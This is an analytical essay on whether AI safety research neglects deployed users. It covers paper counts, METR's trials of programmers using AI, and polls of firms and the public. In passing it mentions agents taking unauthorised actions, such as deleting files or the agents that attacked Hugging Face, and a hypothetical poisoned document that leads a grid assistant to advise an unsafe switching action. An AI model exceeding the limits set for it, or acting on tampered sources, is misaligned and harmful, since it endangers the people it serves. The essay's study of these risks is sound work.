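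In the same count, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about keeping control of AI systems, deceptive scheming by those systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. This undermines the common view that a focus on catastrophe leads researchers to neglect today's users.

### How far to trust the count

Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the papers in two stages. In the first, a cheap model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. They told it to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, because the second stage could remove papers included by mistake but could not recover any that had been left out. That left 8,374 papers. In the second stage, another version of the model followed much longer instructions to rate how central the safety or ethics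 concern was to each abstract. Silva and Oduro dropped papers where the concern was only a side note, and the model labelled the methods and evidence of the rest.

The researchers then repeated both stages on samples, using a model from a different family. The two models agreed on 85% of papers about whether the concern was more than a side note. Because most papers pass that test, some agreement is expected by chance. Two models that each passed 77% of papers at random would agree about 65% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a level conventionally called moderate. One of the researchers reviewed the 34 disagreements on this label and sided with the original model in 29.

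The agreement figures cover several labels, including those for race and social harm, but not the labels for methods and evidence used in the table, and this gap matters more for the question of contact with users. Abstracts can also leave out a user study that takes up half the paper. The row for deployed systems has only about 17 safety papers, so a few dozen missed ones would change the percentage considerably. Still, the model would have had to miss nearly 90, all of them safety papers, for safety to match ethics.

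The definition of safety probably affects the result more than any labelling error. Silva and Oduro counted only research on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this definition because developers of frontier models use it in their own safety policies. They normally classed work on social bias in chatbots and on protecting people's privacy as ethics. Part of the contrast therefore comes from how they sorted the papers, since research on harm to people tends to require studying people. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, had used a broader definition for many of the same conferences. Only 27.3% of the papers they called safety met Silva and Oduro's definition, and most of the others fell under reliability or general machine learning.

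The sample also leaves out journals, workshops, preprints, the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, and everything companies and nonprofits publish themselves. Krishnan was addressing organisations, and many safety organisations release their main findings as reports on their own websites, so the count misses much of what they produce.

### Safety and ethics researchers seldom write together

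Ethics researchers already know how to run audits and participant studies, and safety researchers could learn these methods by co-writing papers with ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of the links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

That figure makes the two groups sound more separate than they are. Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by the keywords in their papers, and 51% of those with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. They also stress that a few people connect the two fields, since the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. But when they randomly shuffled the labels among the same authors, the share was still 86.4%, so most of this concentration doesn't depend on who works on safety and who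 works on ethics.

Their best evidence of a divide is less dramatic. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. That is a real separation, but their word "schism" seems too strong. Researchers can also pick up a method by reading about it, which co-authorship data doesn't capture.

### A wider definition of safety

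Evidence from real use looks scarce under a broader definition too. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large AI companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. They counted 1,178 on the safety or reliability of AI systems, before or after release. They also searched titles and abstracts for signs of high-stakes use or its hazards, such as hospitals, finance, misinformation, persuasion, false answers and copyright. About 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones matched.

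These percentages are shares of all the generative AI papers (67 of 1,527 corporate papers and 217 of 3,578 academic ones), not of the 1,178 on safety and reliability. The totals are smaller than 9,439 because Strauss and colleagues credited each institution only with its share of a paper's authors. Much of this research is about making models more capable, and few people would expect it to mention settings such as hospitals.

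Keyword searches are also imprecise. The medical search looked for words such as "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would miss a paper that referred only to doctors and patients. It would also catch a paper that mentioned hospitals but tested a model only on exam questions. Some gaps are too large for these errors to explain. The companies had about six papers on behavioural issues such as persuasion and flattery, and neither they nor the universities had any on addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. Families were already suing Character.ai, whose bots play fictional companions, over alleged harm of this kind to teenagers. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering.

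For a more relevant estimate, they asked two AI models what share of the papers on testing and evaluation dealt substantively with systems after release, through live monitoring, user studies or data from real operation. The answer was between 15% and 35%. This range is rough because both models left many papers unclassified, but it is far above the 0.8% of narrowly defined safety papers that drew on deployed systems. People who test AI in the broad sense seem to study its use much more often than frontier safety specialists do.

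Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk that treats the model itself as the source of danger. Commercial incentives don't easily explain why universities, which don't sell chatbots, had a share only two percentage points higher than the companies'.

### Why a good test score may not carry over

Automated metrics are often scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a rule for marking the answers. Any benchmark raises the question of external validity, or how far its results hold outside test conditions.

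Suppose a team builds a benchmark of false health claims, and a model learns to reject nearly all of them. Then a new claim spreads online that taking acetaminophen (paracetamol) in pregnancy causes autism, and many people ask chatbots whether it is true. The benchmark has no question about this claim, so the model's score will stay the same however well or badly it answers them.

Li, Tang and colleagues wrote this scenario for interviews with five people who build safety benchmarks, reported in *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026). One interviewee described a similar real change, the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. All five knew that benchmarks go out of date, but only one regularly updated his, and the others had no plans to. One had meant to improve his benchmark but lost the incentive because he never heard whether anyone had adopted it. "We didn't really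 know how our benchmark was being used," he said. Another needed fresh data that he couldn't easily get.

None of the five people Li and colleagues interviewed used published benchmarks in their own evaluations of AI systems. Those in industry relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback. This suggests that staff at some companies know more about AI in use than the companies publish, and that outsiders learn little of it because companies rarely share their internal evaluations. The sample is small, and Li and colleagues found the interviewees mainly through their own contacts and social media. The interviewees also worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, so they can't speak for researchers who worry about loss of control.

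Laboratory conditions can also mislead researchers about large-scale harm. In *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often assume they can test a system offline and inspect its model, while the people who run power grids or water systems can't stop the service and may depend on a model that only its vendor understands. They describe a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant recommends an unsafe switching action because an attacker has tampered with one of its source documents. The operator is tired and short of time, and the advice looks like normal procedure. A test of the model alone would leave out the operator's tiredness, the lack of time and the grid's old equipment, all of which affect how much damage follows. Researchers who care most about disasters therefore also have reason to study deployment.

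### Who can see how people use AI

Advocates can plausibly reply that outsiders can't get the data. AI companies hold the logs of what people ask and how the model responds, along with their own records of incidents. According to Strauss and colleagues, independent researchers have to rely on cases reported in the press and a few limited collections of chats. Companies have reason to withhold their logs, which might show bias, leaks of private information or manipulation, and be used in a lawsuit.

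Strauss and colleagues propose tiered access. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand what they needed. Companies and researchers would get some legal protection in return. People who want safety researchers to know AI's users better might welcome this, but it would probably impose new duties on developers, and many who make the charge want developers to have fewer.

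The lack of data explains why outsiders rarely analyze logs, but that is only part of the shortage. Researchers can watch thirty office workers use a chatbot, or send test cases to a hiring program and see which applicants it rejects, without a developer's permission. Academic ethics researchers face the same barriers, yet about one in ten ethics papers included a human study.

Safety staff inside the companies can study real conversations, and some do. Anthropic built Clio, a tool that finds patterns in people's conversations with Claude while protecting their privacy, and publishes an Economic Index on the kinds of work people use Claude for. In spring 2025, Strauss and colleagues objected that Clio covered only people who used Anthropic's app. It left out businesses that reach the model through the API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to Claude. Those businesses are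 the deployers on Krishnan's list. They are also responsible for their own safeguards, and Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how well they implement those safeguards. The objection is now out of date in one respect, because Anthropic added API traffic to the Economic Index in September 2025.

Anthropic has also reported misuse it found among real accounts. According to Strauss and colleagues, its March 2025 report described recruitment fraud personalised for each victim, malware development, and a network of fake social media accounts run for political influence. These findings come directly from deployment, and a search of conference proceedings would miss them. But Anthropic decides what to publish, and outsiders can't check the conversations behind it. Logs also seldom show what people did with the answers they got.

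### METR's trial of working programmers

Researchers can avoid both problems by recruiting users themselves, as METR did in 2025. METR is close to the kind of organisation Krishnan had in mind. Willison notes that its founder, Beth Barnes, was an alignment researcher at OpenAI.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to carry on with their normal work on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. On average, they had worked on their project for five years. Each programmer listed jobs that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each job, whether the programmer could use AI. If the programmers had chosen for themselves, they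 would have kept AI for the jobs it suited, and the comparison would have made it look more helpful than it was.

The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning told METR they expected savings of nearly 40%.

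The sample was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been from 2% to 39%. These programmers also knew their code unusually well and worked to exacting standards, which left less for AI to add. Becker and colleagues warned that their result did not rule out AI being useful elsewhere, or later models helping in the same setting.

METR's next trial supported the warning. It began in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated in February that AI now cut task times by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect.

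METR also called the new data unreliable. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder, and people who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long a job had taken. The missing people and tasks are probably the ones for which AI saves the most time, so METR thinks the real gain is larger than its estimate. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, put the overall saving at 6%, and at 12% for tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The 19% slowdown dates from early 2025 and no longer describes current AI coding tools.

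METR has since tried cheaper methods. METR (2026) used transcripts of seven of its own staff working with a coding agent in January 2026 to estimate that the agent cut the time for the tasks it helped with by a factor of between 1.5 and 13. It treats this as a soft upper bound on the gain in productivity, because people who do the tasks they hand to AI ten times faster don't become ten times as productive overall.

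METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers that spring. They reported that AI had made their work more valuable, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial. METR doubted the largest claims. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures, and METR judged that the two whose public work it could inspect had overstated what they produced. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed cold took part, so the sample may lean towards those with strong views.

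METR's trial with programmers shows that at least one safety organisation has studied people using AI at work, and more rigorously than it could have by talking to customers. But the trial covered only programmers, the users safety researchers already know best, so it doesn't show how AI affects work in a clinic or a call centre. METR measured time saved because it wants to know how much AI could speed up AI development, and it wasn't looking for harm.

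The METR study also suggests a problem with Krishnan's advice to talk to people who use AI. The 16 programmers were skilled and had just finished the work, but were wrong about whether AI had helped. If METR had only interviewed them, it would have reported that AI made them a fifth faster.

### Which part of safety the counts describe

The evidence supports the charge best for researchers who write peer-reviewed technical papers about highly capable models. They rarely publish evidence from people or organisations that use AI, and the difference between them and ethics researchers is too large to result only from how Silva and Oduro sorted the papers. The paper counts are much weaker evidence about company staff who read user logs or evaluators such as METR, and almost no evidence about campaigners, whose work isn't to write conference papers. Surveys are better evidence than paper counts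 of what deployers and the public worry about.

Ethics research offers more evidence about AI in use than safety research does, but not a great deal. Fewer than one in twenty ethics papers drew on a deployed system, and about as few drew on an audit, while more than two-thirds relied on automated metrics. At NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, almost half of the ethics papers were about privacy.

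Neither count compares safety researchers with the people who make AI more capable. Silva and Oduro didn't code the methods of the other 63,000 or so papers in their collection, so it isn't clear whether distance from users is specific to safety research or common across AI research. The low shares that Strauss and colleagues found across all generative AI papers, from both companies and universities, make the second more likely.

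## Which harms businesses, users and the public put first

Critics who say that safety advocates have the wrong priorities usually mean that the advocates worry about extinction while everyone else worries about more immediate harms. Several surveys from 2026 make it possible to compare the advocates' ranking of harms with those of firms that use AI and of Americans in general. The surveys can't show whose ranking is right, since a majority can misjudge a danger as easily as a small community can.

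### What firms worry about

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. Among respondents, 74% called inaccuracy a highly relevant risk and 72% said the same of cybersecurity. Firms weren't working to reduce every risk they thought relevant, and the gap was especially wide for privacy and intellectual property infringement.

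Far fewer, about 8%, had suffered anything they called an incident, much the same share as the year before. Almost 60% of those respondents rated their organisation's response as satisfactory at best. But IT Brief UK reported that in an earlier McKinsey survey, over half of respondents' organisations had experienced at least one negative consequence from AI. An "incident" is presumably something bad enough to investigate, while a "negative consequence" might be no more than an hour lost to correcting a chatbot's mistake. People can therefore cite one survey to argue that AI rarely harms the organisations that deploy it, or the other to argue that it constantly does.

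Sacks blamed state regulation for hurting start-ups, but nearly two-thirds of the deployers McKinsey surveyed named security and risk concerns as the top barrier to the full use of AI agents, programs that plan and carry out several steps of work on their own. Far fewer named regulatory uncertainty. McKinsey had chosen people whose jobs involve AI risk, so they may have been inclined to name it, and regulation may affect a start-up that builds AI more than a bank that buys it. Still, the finding weakens the claim that safety is something outsiders impose on business.

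Cost also limits the use of AI. In May and June 2026, McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). One in five said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and the share was about the same in large organisations as in smaller ones.

Tinkoff and colleagues also asked which risks organisations were working to reduce. Their list of 15 risks included physical safety, national security and political stability, but not mass casualties or loss of human control over AI, so no firm could have put catastrophe first. Few would have done so even if these had been listed. A hospital can check its own chatbot's summaries, but it can do nothing about how another company trains its next model, so it would be strange for the hospital to report working on that problem.

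The item closest to the advocates' concerns was "unauthorized or unintended action". Tinkoff and colleagues found that the firms with the largest gains from AI, about 6% of the sample, were much more likely than others to be working on it. Perhaps firms that use AI more learn to worry about what their agents do, though firms that make money from AI may simply be better run. An agent that deletes a customer's files without permission is a much smaller problem than the roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face, but in both cases software has gone beyond the limits people set for it. The concerns of deployers and advocates therefore overlap more than the usual contrast suggests.

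The small businesses that officials and investors often cite barely appear in these figures. Tinkoff and colleagues divide organisations at $1 billion in annual revenue. Above that line, 40% of respondents said their organisations were using agents at scale in at least one part of the business, compared with 22% below it, where the share had not grown in a year. But the lower group includes both a dental practice with twenty staff and a company with $900 million in revenue, which are in very different positions when a vendor raises its prices or a regulator asks for a risk assessment.

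In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of the respondents who used AI in their own work were executives or senior managers. Of these, 31% said AI had brought strains such as stress, mental fatigue or pressure to take on more work, compared with 47% of middle managers and other staff. So the survey mostly records the views of people who decide whether to adopt AI, and less those of people whose employer adopted it for them. McKinsey also sells advice on both adopting AI and managing its risks, so it has an interest in reporting that firms need a lot of both. Surveys by statistical agencies or small-business associations would be better evidence.

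### What the public fears, and what it wants

In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Smaller majorities saw a high risk of many jobs being lost (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%) and economic inequality growing (54%). Human extinction came last, at 33%, which is still a very high share for an event that would kill everyone. Almost the same share, 34%, saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier.

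Those five risks did not include privacy, deepfakes or children's safety, so the poll doesn't show how extinction ranks against them. Privacy would probably have ranked high. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from April in which 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped. Voters were less negative about its effect on American job creation (56% to 21%).

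On this evidence, advocates who put extinction first rank their worries differently from the public. But a differently worded question gives a result they would like much more. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten American adults told the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research that the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control. About as many said it should prioritize protecting workers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), only about half thought promoting innovation was extremely or very important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. The administration usually cites innovation and competition with China when it argues against slowing down.

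These polls are compatible. "Human control" could mean a doctor checking a diagnosis or someone still being able to switch off a machine, and respondents could call every goal important. People can also want protection against something they think is unlikely. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the AP that his main concern was jobs, including his own, and he pictured self-driving trucks on the interstate around the clock. He then brought up *The Terminator*, so he seems to have feared machines escaping human control as well.

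The public's view of AI's pace is much clearer. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. The corresponding figures in an AP-NORC poll were 64% and 8%. In a May Economist/YouGov poll, 71% thought AI was developing too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Views of AI are also becoming more negative. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited or more concerned. 52% said more concerned, up two points from a year earlier, and 9% said more excited. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a steeper rise in a survey by Bentley University and Gallup, where nearly four in ten thought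 AI did more harm than good, up from 31% the year before.

Most people want more rules as well. When YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens in spring, 48% said AI should be "much more regulated" and another 27% said "somewhat more". The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. But Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, so many Americans seem to want more regulation while doubting that the government can do it well.

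The public supports some of what safety advocates want, but not all of it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a mid-September YouGov survey of 2,051 adults. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. They wanted development to slow down, but very few wanted it to stop, and most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. These results offer little support to PauseAI and others who want to halt development, but a lot to advocates who want slower progress and outside testing, and to officials who talk about winning a race.

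The public ranks extinction last among its worries, which also counts a little against Sacks's claim that donors to safety causes manufactured the distrust. If a campaign about extinction had produced it, extinction would probably rank higher. Hacking is a partial exception because safety groups warn about it too, though banks do as well.

### People who use AI are worried too

Krishnan wanted safety organisations to hear from people who use AI, and users do give a different and fairly positive account of it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots, up from about a third in 2024. Roughly six in ten of these users said chatbots helped their productivity, and about one in ten said chatbots hurt it.

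Even so, well over half of chatbot users must think AI is advancing too fast or be unsure about its pace. In the same survey, only 21% of all adults thought the pace was about right or too slow, and they would make up only about 43% of users even if every one of them used chatbots. By the same arithmetic, at most about 4% of users can think AI is advancing too slowly, so some of the people who want to speed it up evidently lack their own customers' support on this.

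The pattern by age is similar. Adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, but the youngest were the most pessimistic. Among those under 30, 48% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Young people may be worried for reasons unrelated to how much they use AI, such as having to find a first job. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that their concern is still rising, and that worry about job losses is growing too.

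The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) offers a more direct comparison because it sorts respondents into non-users, light users and heavy users. On one support-or-oppose question from February and March, 53% of non-users were opposed, compared with 48% of both light and heavy users. Only 195 respondents were non-users, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Support was somewhat higher among heavy users, at 26% compared with 18%. Age mattered more, with opposition at 58% among under-30s and 41% among people aged 65 or over. A single question can't show what users as a group want, but this one gives no sign that heavy use turns people into a separate constituency.

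It isn't clear who counts as a user. In a poll from the same month as Pew's, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. In Pew's poll, 60% of respondents read the AI summaries above search results. Some of the "non-users" in these surveys therefore read AI-written text when they search online.

Many people also judge AI's effect on themselves separately from its effect on society. The ABC poll found that 50% thought AI was good for them personally, but 57% thought it was bad for society. After the midterm elections of November 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter critical of the industry, argued that people who use AI every day and still want the industry restrained understand the trade-off and know which part of it they reject. That is plausible, though the polls don't show how many people have thought it through. A safety group that asked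 users only whether the product was useful would miss their views on what AI does to society.

### Why "AI experts" are not the safety advocates

In a survey that Pew carried out in 2024 and published in April 2025, 84% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care, compared with 44% of American adults. For the economy, the figures were 69% and 21%. Futurism reported these figures from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. The gap seems at first to support the critics, but both groups answered before today's models existed.

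Futurism describes the "AI experts" as academic researchers, people in the technology industry and analysts, and they are more hopeful than the public. Safety advocates are on the public's side of this gap, so anyone who takes "AI experts" to mean safety advocates will wrongly conclude that the advocates are far from public opinion. If differing from the public is a fault, then on the economy the experts who are enthusiastic about AI have that fault, as do the investors and officials who agree with them.

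Some researchers treat experts' views on AI safety as something arguments might change. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey designed to see whether AI experts reacted differently to different arguments for AI safety. Each expert read one of four texts. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that did not discuss existential risk. Such a survey would make little sense if experts and safety advocates were the same people.

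A researcher can expect AI to improve medicine and also share the worry about extinction that the AI Impacts survey recorded. Neither Pew's questions about benefits nor the AI Impacts question about extinction measures both beliefs. So a critic who quotes the experts' optimism and an advocate who quotes their alarm can both be reporting the surveys accurately.

Stanford does not explain the gap. Futurism suggests that AI's success depends on creating a permanent underclass and that industry insiders know it, but it gives no evidence that this is why the experts answered as they did. It seems more likely that people who choose to work on a technology, and earn their living from it, tend to expect good things of it. They may also know more about what it can do for medicine.

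### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other worries

Critics concerned with bias and other present harms of AI have often argued that a group that ranks extinction first might draw attention away from those harms, even if nobody adopts its ranking. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this argument in three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

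Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's as a source of immediate harms, and the third's as beneficial. The fourth group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in how sensational they were. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to look for a convenient result afterwards.

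The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. In the first study, they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. If such warnings distracted people from immediate harms, concern about those harms should have fallen.

One result in the second study supported the distraction theory. People who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least that large if there were no real effect.)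 When they asked again in the third study, with 4,800 people, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. Judging from the p-value they report, the third study makes a drop of more than about a fifth of a point unlikely.

People also thought AI was much more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were much more likely, whichever headlines they had read. They thought either kind of harm would have about the same impact if it occurred. The immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job losses, so this ranking agrees with the later ABC poll.

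The experiments have limits. Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in online studies for pay. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples by ideology and gender, but that doesn't make them representative. Participants saw only five headlines each, far fewer than they would see in months of news coverage. All three studies date from the first half of 2024, when no frontier developer was publicly calling for a slowdown. The rating scales also let people score both dangers eight out of ten, so they don't show which danger people would put first if a legislative committee had time for only one AI bill.

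For that reason the experiments don't test the version of the argument that matters most for policy, which concerns institutions. A foundation could move its entire budget from discrimination to loss of control without changing how the public answers a survey. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the tendency to see AI systems as human, accepts that the experimental finding is evidence against the claim that talk of future catastrophe distracts individuals. It leaves open whether such talk affects what institutions discuss, whom they fund and consult, and what regulators attend to. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas in AI governance can make documented social and economic harms harder to see.

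Some people on the safety side have claimed more than the experiments support. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes described the result more carefully for the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

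### From a poll answer to a vote

The wording of a poll question can change the results more than a year of news does. Gottfried and colleagues at Pew found in February that 40% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society, while the ABC poll found in October that 57% thought it was bad for society. Pew let people choose "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", and 44% did, whereas almost everyone in the ABC poll picked a side. Opinion may have worsened between the two polls, and Pew asked about the next 20 years. But Pew's measure of concern rose by only two points in a year, so the lack of a middle option in the ABC poll probably explains most of the difference.

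Poll questions about China have the same problem. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. That question made people choose between caution and competition. The CBS poll let respondents support both, and most wanted AI to slow down and the United States to develop it faster than China. An advocate can cite the first poll and an official the second, and each will appear to have public support.

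*AI Polling Memo* (2026), from the consumer group Public Citizen, reports that 76% of voters prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". The wording gives an argument for only one answer. That may not have changed the total much, since 75% of YouGov's respondents wanted more regulation without any such prompting. But the finding is a doubtful guide to how people will vote, because candidates also differ on taxes, abortion and prices.

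*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll from May in which 40% of voters thought it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation and 37% thought it very urgent. But Narayanan and Kapoor observed from Gallup's polls that almost nobody mentions it when asked to name the country's most important problem. Both findings can be accurate, because people can call an issue urgent when someone raises it even if it wasn't on their minds beforehand. Critics who say the public doesn't care and advocates who say it is desperate for action have each mistaken one of these measures for the whole of public opinion.

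People are also more likely to expect AI to cut jobs in general than to worry about losing their own. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that seven in ten Americans think AI will reduce the number of jobs. In the same poll, 10% of employed people were very concerned and 20% somewhat concerned about their own job becoming obsolete, up from 6% and 15% a year earlier. In McKinsey's sample of mostly senior staff, only 13% said AI made them anxious about their career prospects. Someone may sincerely tell a pollster that AI threatens jobs and still not feel threatened enough to change their vote.

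Data centres were the part of AI that did matter to voters in November. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from its exit polls that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not their most crucial issue, and that big majorities opposed having one built in their community. General views of AI played a part, since voters who thought it did more harm than good were against data centres. But in CBS's polling earlier in the year, scepticism about a local data centre came from its perceived effects on the environment and on resources. Those complaints come from third parties, whom Krishnan's list left out, and have little to do with extinction.

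## What everyday experience can show about rare risks

One argument for listening to users and deployers is that using AI has taught them which fears are sound. Polls don't show whether it has, because they only record what people fear. The argument is clearly right about some failures. If a program that drafts clinical notes keeps getting drug doses wrong, the doctors who correct the drafts will know within days, without any theory of AI, because the mistakes are frequent and visible, and correcting them takes time.

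Developers depend on this kind of evidence too. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan (2026) writes that a developer can learn only so much in a laboratory, and that some failures appear only in the full range of real use. Sheahan's method uses AI models to infer what went wrong from users' responses. This supports Krishnan up to a point, since an OpenAI researcher is treating users' reactions as evidence that tests can't supply. But the method depends on users reacting to a failure, and someone who believes a false answer has no reason to object.

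Users are unlikely to notice harm that comes later or affects someone else. A programmer may be happy with code that works and leave the company before an attacker finds the security flaw in it. An employer whose screening program rejects good applicants sees only the people it lets through, and an applicant usually can't tell a program's mistake from an ordinary rejection. Customers also have no experience with models that developers haven't released.

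People also have the least experience of modern AI where its mistakes would matter most. *AI as Normal Technology* describes software that predicts who will commit a crime, make an insurance claim or mistreat a child. Most of these systems use decades-old statistics, mainly simple regressions on a few hand-picked facts, and none of the methods behind chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor give safety as a major reason. To their credit, deployers have evidently been cautious, but as a result, years of good experiences with chatbots are little evidence of what would happen if an agency let the same technology make decisions in these areas.

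### A harm that strikes one user in 100,000

Rarity is a separate problem, because a single firm may have too few users to see a rare harm. Suppose an AI product seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week, and each user's risk is independent of the others'. The probability that a firm with 10,000 staff using the product has no cases in a given week is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%. Its managers could then honestly report that they'd had no trouble.

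Their clean record does put an upper limit on the risk. If the risk p were about 3 in 10,000, a clean week would have a 5% chance of happening, because (1 − p)^10,000 would be about 0.05. A higher risk would make a clean week even less likely, so the managers can say with 95% confidence that the risk is below 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of people observed. But this limit is thirty times the true risk in this example. To lower it to one in 100,000, the managers would need a clean week from 300,000 people.

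If the product has 1.2 billion weekly users, the same risk produces 12,000 cases a week. An official who asked a few dozen firms about their experience could easily miss the problem. A developer or regulator that collected reports from everywhere would have a much better chance of finding it.

Pooled experience can also help the critics' case. If 1.2 billion people used a product for a week and nobody suffered a particular harm, the same rule would put its weekly risk below one in 400 million. A longer period helps too, because over a year the firm with 10,000 staff should expect about five cases and has less than a 1% chance of seeing none. All of this assumes that people recognise the cases they meet. If they recognise only one in ten, a week with no recognised cases at the firm puts the upper limit on the weekly risk at 3 in 1,000. The yearly figure also assumes that the product stays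 the same, but developers often replace their models within months.

Whether cases are independent matters even more. Suppose instead that the harm comes from faulty installations, that one installation in 1,000 is faulty, and that a faulty one harms 1% of its users each week. The average risk is still one in 100,000. But a hospital group whose 10,000 staff all use a single installation has a 99.9% chance of seeing no cases and a 0.1% chance of seeing about a hundred. If it sees no cases, it has good evidence that its own installation works but almost no evidence about anyone else's. Those 10,000 people count as roughly one observation of the product as a whole, so the limit of 3 in 10,000 no longer holds.

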